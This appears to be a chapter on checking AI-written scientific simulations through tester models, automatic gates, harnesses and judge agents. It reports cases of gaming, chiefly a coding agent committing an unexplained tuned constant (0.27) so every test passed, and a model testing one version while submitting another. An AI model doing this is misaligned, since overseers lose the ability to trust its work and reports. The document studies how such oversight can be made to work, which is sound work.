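Because so many agents had tested their programs badly, Hamdi and colleagues tried giving the testing to a second model. Both models receive the specification. The coder writes the program, and the tester gets a compiled version that it can run but not read. The tester writes its own tests from the specification, keeps them between versions, and sends the coder written feedback that names the failed tests. Only the tester can approve the program.

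Hiding the source code from the tester matters because a tester that reads the code might copy its assumptions. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a solver for a soft material under large stretching. The solver reproduced a known solution for uniform stretching to within about 10⁻¹¹, which many overseers would accept. GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, tried other loads and meshes and found failures, which led to a correction. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same distance. Every point inside should have moved by that distance too, but one did not, and Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests and the benchmark's own evaluation.

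With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, Pass³ was 88.8%. Swapping the roles gave 84.7%. When each model worked alone and gave a single answer without running any code, Astra scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4%.

The comparison is not a fair test of separate roles. The pair could run code, revise it many times and use up to two million tokens per task, while the single models had one answer each. Claude Opus 5 gained 11 points just from being able to run and revise its own code, so part of the pair's improvement probably comes from that ability too. Nobody ran Astra or Fable alone as an agent on these tasks. Hamdi and his co-authors call the experiment exploratory and leave a comparison with equal computing budgets to future work.

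The tester also approved wrong programs, in 6 of 85 runs with Fable as the tester and 10 of 85 with Astra. Four of Fable's six mistaken approvals were for the triangular element that almost every model got wrong. The specifications were unusually complete, and with a vaguer request the coder and the tester could easily share a wrong assumption.

### A constant that matched the reference program

Even tests with independent answers can let a wrong program through if the AI can adjust the program until they pass. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how Claude Code, under Nguyen's supervision, wrote about 2,100 lines of code to predict how galaxies cluster. The tests were written before the code, and their expected values came from CLASS-PT, an established program. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, Nguyen logged 15 issues. The agent resolved ten by itself, and Nguyen helped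 it resolve two more faster by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size. The other three needed his knowledge of physics.

The most serious problem was a design that could not represent the physics. The motion of galaxies distorts their apparent positions along the line of sight, which blurs one feature of their clustering more in some directions than in others. The agent's design assumed equal blurring in all directions. Six of the nine outputs were wrong by between 8% and 86%. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, improving one output while making another worse. The tests revealed the errors but did not identify the design as their cause.

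Nguyen asked the agent in general terms to reconsider its design, but it reaffirmed the design and continued. When he told it that the blurring depends on direction, it rebuilt that part of the program in one session, and the errors fell to about 2% or less.

Two outputs were still wrong by 1–2%. The agent added a constant to scale one correction term, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change. But 0.27 appeared nowhere in CLASS-PT, and no derivation produced it. It was the value that best masked the remaining error for one set of cosmological parameters, much as a 14% higher diffusivity masks heat loss through the sides of a half-metre rod.

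Nguyen caught this within the hour. Setting the constant to 0 pushed some errors above 1%, which suggested that it was making up for a fault elsewhere, but removing a genuine physical term would also make the results worse. Nguyen settled the question by asking the agent what the constant corresponded to in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it corresponded to nothing. The fault was that one part of the calculation still assumed equal blurring in all directions. Correcting it took three lines, and all nine outputs then passed with no tuned constants.

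Nguyen draws several rules from the project. Tests should cover several sets of parameters, because a constant tuned at one set is usually wrong at another. Every constant needs a derivation or a source. Software should set each tuned constant to a limiting value and rerun the tests before accepting a change. A person should step in after about five to ten sessions without steady progress.

The evidence for these rules varies. The project had tests at several sets of parameters from the start, but by Nguyen's account they did not expose the 0.27. It also had a written rule against "fudge factors" from the start. The agent followed the rule's wording but missed its point, because it treated the constant as a free parameter of an existing formula. Asking where the number came from did work, and an overseer can ask that about any constant in any program.

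### Two project records and one benchmark

The two cosmology projects show in detail how a wrong program gets past its tests, but not how often this happens, because each is a single project described by the people who supervised it. Any bug that nobody noticed is missing from the record. Nguyen intervened only when the agent was stuck, so his log contains no cases in which his judgement was worse than the agent's. The credit for each fix also rests partly on his memory. The projects are not fully independent, since one of the physicists behind spectroxide also worked with Nguyen on the software that his module extends.

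Nguyen concludes that how he supervised the agent mattered more than the model's capability. His project can't support that comparison, because he didn't repeat the work with a stronger model or with different supervision. Both projects used Claude models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones might have found some of these bugs on their own.

The finite element benchmark can measure how often a model submits a wrong program, because it has a reference program for every task and five attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 submitted a wrong program in 19 of its 170 attempts as an agent, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 68. But each task is one function with a precise specification, without the vague requests and months of accumulated changes that make real projects hard. The rates could be higher or lower for a whole simulation.

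The best-supported finding across the three studies is that a test can pass because its expected value came from the program, or from the same misunderstanding as the program. This happened with a bar problem in the benchmark, a cosmology code with hundreds of tests, and a checklist of experiments. A more capable model will make fewer mistakes, but a test that copies a mistake will still pass.

### Testing the tests

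An overseer who receives a program together with its tests can check the tests first. One way is to plant bugs in the program, as Knupp did at Sandia, and see whether the tests catch them. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) describes a version of this for factory scheduling. AI agents wrote programs to plan which machine does which job and when. Instead of the agents' own checkers, the researchers used separate ones that shared no code with the scheduling programs. They tried these checkers on deliberately corrupted schedules, and the checkers rejected every one.

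Planting bugs measures only whether a test is sensitive to changes in the program. The test that requires 32.6 °C in the middle of the rod would fail after almost any change, so it would do very well, even though 32.6 °C is the wrong answer. The overseer also has to know where each expected value came from.

Baker and colleagues now require anyone who adds code to spectroxide to list an independent source for every expected value in their tests. The source can be a formula, a published result or an argument from units, and the team rejects code whose tests lack one. The list is quick to read, even for someone who does not know Rust, and an overseer can ask an AI for one with any program. For the rod, it would give a formula as the source for 37.3 °C and only the program itself for 32.6 °C. The overseer should still look up a few of the sources, since an AI can attach a plausible reference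 to a number it took from its own output. Where no source exists, the overseer can supply a manufactured solution instead.

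## Building the checks into a simulation agent

A person can check one AI-written simulation by hand, but when an agent produces dozens a day, software has to run the checks on each one. Developers call such an automatic check a gate. A simulation that fails a gate goes back for repair or is rejected.

Cheap gates come first, so that a missing boundary condition doesn't cost a night of computing. For the aluminium rod, the gates might be:

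| Gate, from cheap to costly | What passing it shows | A wrong rod program that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The package can read the input | One with no time derivative |
| Units and boundary conditions | The quantities fit together and each end has a condition | One with copper's diffusivity |
| Match with the request | The equations and values are the requested ones | One with insulated sides, if the request didn't mention the sides |
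| Execution | The solver finishes without an error | The one with the spacing bug |
| Conservation | The rod loses exactly as much heat as flows out | One that ignores heat loss through bare sides |
| Mesh refinement | The result is near the value the program converges to | One with a coefficient 1% too large |
| Comparison with data | The model agrees with these measurements | One with the diffusivity raised by 14% to hide a leak |

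Even checks made before the run can remove many errors. In OpenFOAM, for example, the "totalPressure" boundary condition needs different parameters for compressible and incompressible flow, so an AI can get it wrong by copying it from a tutorial for the other kind of flow. In *PhyNiKCE*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) extracted rules of this kind from about 400 tutorial cases and from OpenFOAM's source code. Their software uses the rules to choose a compatible solver, turbulence model and boundary conditions before the AI writes the files. On flow problems that had no matching tutorial, accuracy rose from 26% to 51%, and the agent needed 59% fewer rounds of self-correction.

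### Tying the evidence to one version

An agent can test one version of a program and submit another, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the finite element benchmark. MOOSEnger, the agent that writes MOOSE inputs, prevents this by making the decision to accept an input outside the language model.

As Li and colleagues describe it, the model writes a draft, and the surrounding software (the harness) freezes a copy before testing it. Test results apply only to that copy. If the model changes even one line, the harness treats the file as a new version that has to pass all the checks again. If the new version fails, the last accepted one stays in place. The harness ignores the model's confidence and won't report a simulation as complete until the accepted version has run. It also checks for repairs that repeat in a cycle, and after a fixed number of attempts it stops and shows the unsolved errors.

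Li and colleagues tested the harness on 200 requests in eight families, from simple diffusion to reactor meshes. An input passed if MOOSE ran it and reported no error:

| Model | Alone | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 179 of 200 (89.5%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 200 | 153 of 200 (76.5%) |

The gain is large partly because the models working alone had one attempt, with no documentation and no chance to run the file. The harness supplied documentation, a way to run the file, and the gates, and Li and colleagues have not yet measured how much each part contributes. Song and colleagues' models got most of their inputs to run with little more than MOOSE's error messages. That study used different requests and a looser definition of running, but its results suggest that much of MOOSEnger's gain comes from letting the model try again.

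The 89.5% also measures only whether inputs run, and an input that runs can still encode the wrong equations. Li and colleagues therefore treat a manufactured solution as a separate, stronger test.

### Testing a run against physical laws

AutoMOOSE (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) splits the judgement of a run between two agents. The Reviewer checks only whether the run finished, and the Skeptic then tests the finished run against laws it has to obey.

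Its main application is grain growth. A metal consists of small crystals called grains, and when it is hot the large ones grow at the expense of the small ones. For many grains in two dimensions, the number N should follow

1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = k × t

where N₀ is the number at the start and k is a constant that depends on the temperature. The Skeptic checks that the run reached its end time, that it started with the requested number of grains, and that the number never rose. Finally, it plots 1/N against time and requires a rising straight line with an R² of at least 0.90. (R² measures how well a line fits, and 1 is perfect.)

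Manna and colleagues ran 25 tasks. All 25 inputs were valid, 19 runs finished and showed grains disappearing, and 15 passed every test. Four of the six unfinished runs used placeholder material constants that a faulty part of the generator had left in. The other two were three-dimensional problems with time steps that were too large.

The four runs that finished but failed the Skeptic's tests are harder to interpret. Their grains disappeared as expected, but the line's fit was slightly too poor to pass. A correct simulation can fail this way because a small sample of grains does not follow the law closely. Human-written simulations in a separate 15-grain comparison would also have failed, with an R² of 0.75 at 450 K, where only two grains vanished, and 0.80 at 600 K. The benchmark used the same 0.90 limit to define success, so it is unsurprising that it and the Skeptic picked the same 15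 runs. The Skeptic did not clearly catch a finished run with the wrong physics in any of the 25 tasks.

Exact laws make better pass/fail checks. Manna and colleagues also had AutoMOOSE simulate an iron-chromium alloy separating into two phases, during which the total amount of chromium can't change. The total drifted by 6 parts in a million, within the limit of 10. That kind of limit doesn't depend on how many grains are in the sample. But a conservation check can't show whether the amounts were right to begin with, as with Taverniers and colleagues' carbon dioxide runs.

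When a run fails for a reason the software recognises, AutoMOOSE can retry it up to three times with a shorter time step, a finer mesh or a longer simulated period. The repair step can't change the physics, for example by deleting a term of the equation or adding a constant like the 0.27 in Nguyen's cosmology code.

### Deciding when a run is finished

Many flows need time to settle, and a run that stops early can look complete. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes an agent that runs OpenFOAM simulations but uses fixed rules to decide whether a run is complete. Each type of flow has its own list of checks and limits. The AI model proposes the next step from a short list, such as continuing the run or refining the mesh, and the rules return "accept", "reject" or "inconclusive".

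One of their cases is air speeding up through a nozzle. After 1 millisecond of simulated time, the conditions at the exit were within 0.7% of a simplified theory. But the flow in and the flow out still differed by 1.35%, and the limit was 0.1%, so the run had to continue to 6 milliseconds. A finished run of the same nozzle differed from the theory by up to 1.8%. Using agreement with the theory as the stopping rule would have ended the run too soon.

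A mass-balance check has to suit the flow. In a simulation of air hitting a step at twice the speed of sound, the flow out was 16% below the flow in at the end of the run. Air was piling up behind a moving shock wave, so the gap was not an error. The check for this type of flow therefore also counts the change in stored mass, and with that term the sum balanced almost exactly.

The hardest case was turbulent air passing a cube. The solver finished, and the average drag had settled to within 0.1%. But the small sideways force was still oscillating, and its average size doubled between the first and second halves of the final stretch. The rule allowed growth of 25%, so the run failed the check. Oza and colleagues say they wrote this rule after they had the cube data, so it does not show that they would have thought of it in advance.

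They then tested whether a language model could make these decisions by itself. They took the records of an accepted run and altered one entry at a time, for example to show that the solver had not completed. The evidence given to the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, included 13 of the 18 alterations. The model accepted 12 of those 13 runs in all three repeats, usually because the run had reached its planned end time. When the fixed checks made the decisions, no altered run was accepted.

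This doesn't show that the rules have to overrule the model. When the same model saw the results of the checks, it never proposed accepting a run that had failed one. A simple rule with no model reached the same verdicts as the full system. The model is small, and a stronger one might do better on the raw evidence. But there seems to be little reason to ask a model for a verdict that a few lines of code can give. The model is more useful for reading the request and suggesting repairs.

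Fixed rules can also be wrong. An early version of CFD Forge mistook a routine line in OpenFOAM's start-up message for a fatal error and rejected a healthy run. The language model, which had been told to trust the checks, accepted the rejection.

### Looking at pictures of the flow

Gates rely on rules, but some mistakes are easier to see than to write a rule for. In AI CFD Scientist, an agent draws pictures of each finished flow simulation, and a model that can interpret images checks first that they are readable, then whether they show the features that the request implies. Somasekharan and colleagues planted 16 failures that the solver's own checks had missed, such as a wrong geometry, and the image check found 14. It also flagged the impossible negative distances behind the backward-facing step.

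*Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) applies a similar method to physics animations. The system takes eight frames from each animation and asks a model questions such as whether the wave moves smoothly from left to right. The feedback goes to the agent that wrote the code, at a cost of about 20 cents per animation. Most of the test scenarios reached the target score, but that score only measures how the motion looks.

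Pictures are good for finding a missing vortex or a flow that goes the wrong way, but bad for finding small numerical errors, such as the one from the rod program's spacing bug, which nobody would notice without a second curve to compare. Some runs that stop too early probably also look fine in pictures. Oza and colleagues compared pictures of the sideways velocity around the cube at four times and found them almost indistinguishable, although the swings in the recorded force were growing.

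### The Judge Agent

The most striking figures for automatic gates come from Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*. One agent turns a request into a written specification, another writes and runs the solver, and the Judge Agent checks the work of both. Before the run, it tests whether:

1. the units are consistent;
2. the boundary and initial conditions are complete and compatible;
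3. the problem has a single solution that changes only slightly when the data do, and the chosen method will converge to it;
4. the specification describes the right type of problem;
5. the computer can afford the required accuracy.

After the run, it checks things like conservation, symmetry and physical limits. A failed check sends the work back, up to three times.

Yang counted silent failures in 134 cases. Without the Judge there were 56 (42%). The five checks before the run cut this to 8 (6%), and the checks after the run reduced it to 2 (1.5%). Yang had used 12 of the cases to design the checks, so success on those was almost guaranteed, but leaving them out barely changes the rates. By the paper's figures, the other 122 cases had about 51 silent failures without the Judge and 2 with it.

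The best evidence is a set of 72 tasks from 12 outside scientists, who had already solved the problems themselves. The success rate was 53% without the Judge and 89% with it:

| Outcome with the Judge | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 58 |
| Correct, but flagged for review | 6 |
| Refused, because the problem had no well-defined answer | 3 |
| Refused, because the request was ambiguous | 2 |
| Ran out of memory | 2 |
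| Wrong | 1 |

A system that refused every task would have no silent failures, but the Judge refused only five of these tasks, three of them correctly.

Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system, and calls this a significant conflict of interest. Someone outside the company collected the 72 tasks before any of them ran, and the scientists compared the results with their own. The three researchers independently repeated the work only for the 12 design problems. I'd treat the figures as promising but not settled until someone unconnected with the company repeats the 72 tasks.

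The error bounds also require a correct specification, which a language model writes. Yang deliberately made 20 requests ambiguous or incomplete, and the model got the equations wrong in four of them. Yang reports in one place that the Judge caught all four, and in another that it catches 75%.

The two remaining silent failures both occurred at points where a system can go one of two ways. A straight column under a heavy load, for example, can buckle to the left or to the right, and a tiny difference determines which. A solver can follow the wrong branch and still pass every check. Yang suggests changing the inputs by 5% and flagging any answer that changes sharply, but hasn't tried it.

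### Who does the checking

A program that an AI has just written lacks an established package's record of use. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, the physicist Engelhardt (2026) argues that users of a popular library share the work of checking it, whereas an AI-written simulation is "an artifact with a population of one". Its one user has to do all the checking, and do it again for the next program.

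Engelhardt adds that this matters more for simulations than for most software. If an AI writes a calendar app that loses appointments, the owner will notice while using it, but nobody can tell from a plot that a stress is 10% too low. It is therefore safe to hand work to an AI only where the user can still check the result. Most of the checks Engelhardt recommends take minutes each: confirming the units and rough size, running a case with a known answer, trying a smaller time step, and tracking a conserved quantity.

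Each program is new, but the gates can be reused. Li and colleagues ran GPT 5.2 and Gemma through the same harness, and would not need to rewrite it for another model. A gate that takes 40 hours to build and saves an hour on each program makes up that time after 40 programs. If thousands of people use a gate, it also builds up the kind of record that Engelhardt credits to libraries. When it rejects good work, somebody complains and the developers fix the gate, as happened with CFD Forge's false alarm.

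I find this convincing for the gates that take the least compute, such as units and syntax checks, which work the same way in every program. It is less convincing further up the list. CFD Forge needs a new set of rules for each type of flow, and the grain-growth law is no use for a heat sink. People also complain less about a gate that accepts bad work than about one that rejects good work, because they don't notice the bad work. Once a gate is widely used, agents make a great many attempts to pass it, so some programs will pass only because they happen to suit the gate.

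A shared gate also can't check a program against what a particular user meant. Whoever asked for the program still has to check that it solves the right problem, as Engelhardt says, even if every other check takes no effort.

### What the designs leave to people

Li and colleagues say that qualified users remain responsible for the choice of model, the reference data, the treatment of uncertainty and the acceptance criteria. In practice, these four jobs fall to whoever oversees the agent.

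The first is the specification. No gate in these systems checks whether it is correct, so an overseer who reads only one document should read the specification.

Somebody also has to choose the model. The agent in CFD Forge can't decide that its nozzle needs friction, because the rules for that type of flow assume no friction. Yang's checks can establish that an equation has one stable solution, but not that the sides of the real rod are insulated.

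Of these systems, AI CFD Scientist comes closest to having a gate that compares results with reference data, and that gate depends on what the user supplies. An agent can request a measurement or look one up, but someone has to judge whether the experiment resembles the model's intended use and withhold some of the results from the agent.

The thresholds in an agent's checks should depend on the decision the simulation supports, as V&V 40 sets out. AI CFD Scientist requires a fuller mesh study only if a result changes by more than 5%. It refines the mesh so little that, with a second-order method, a result that changes by just under 5% could still have an error of almost 24%. That might be acceptable for a first look at a design, but not for a safety case.

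A simulation agent should not be able to accept a result until someone has set the threshold for accepting it. CFD Forge enforces this rule. In one case, a user asked whether a result for air hitting a step at three times the speed of sound depended on the mesh. The agent ran the case with 4,032 cells and again with 16,128. Both runs passed their checks and the model proposed accepting the result, but the software returned "inconclusive" because nobody had specified how much change between the two meshes would be acceptable. An overseer can set that number in a minute, and should do so before seeing the results.
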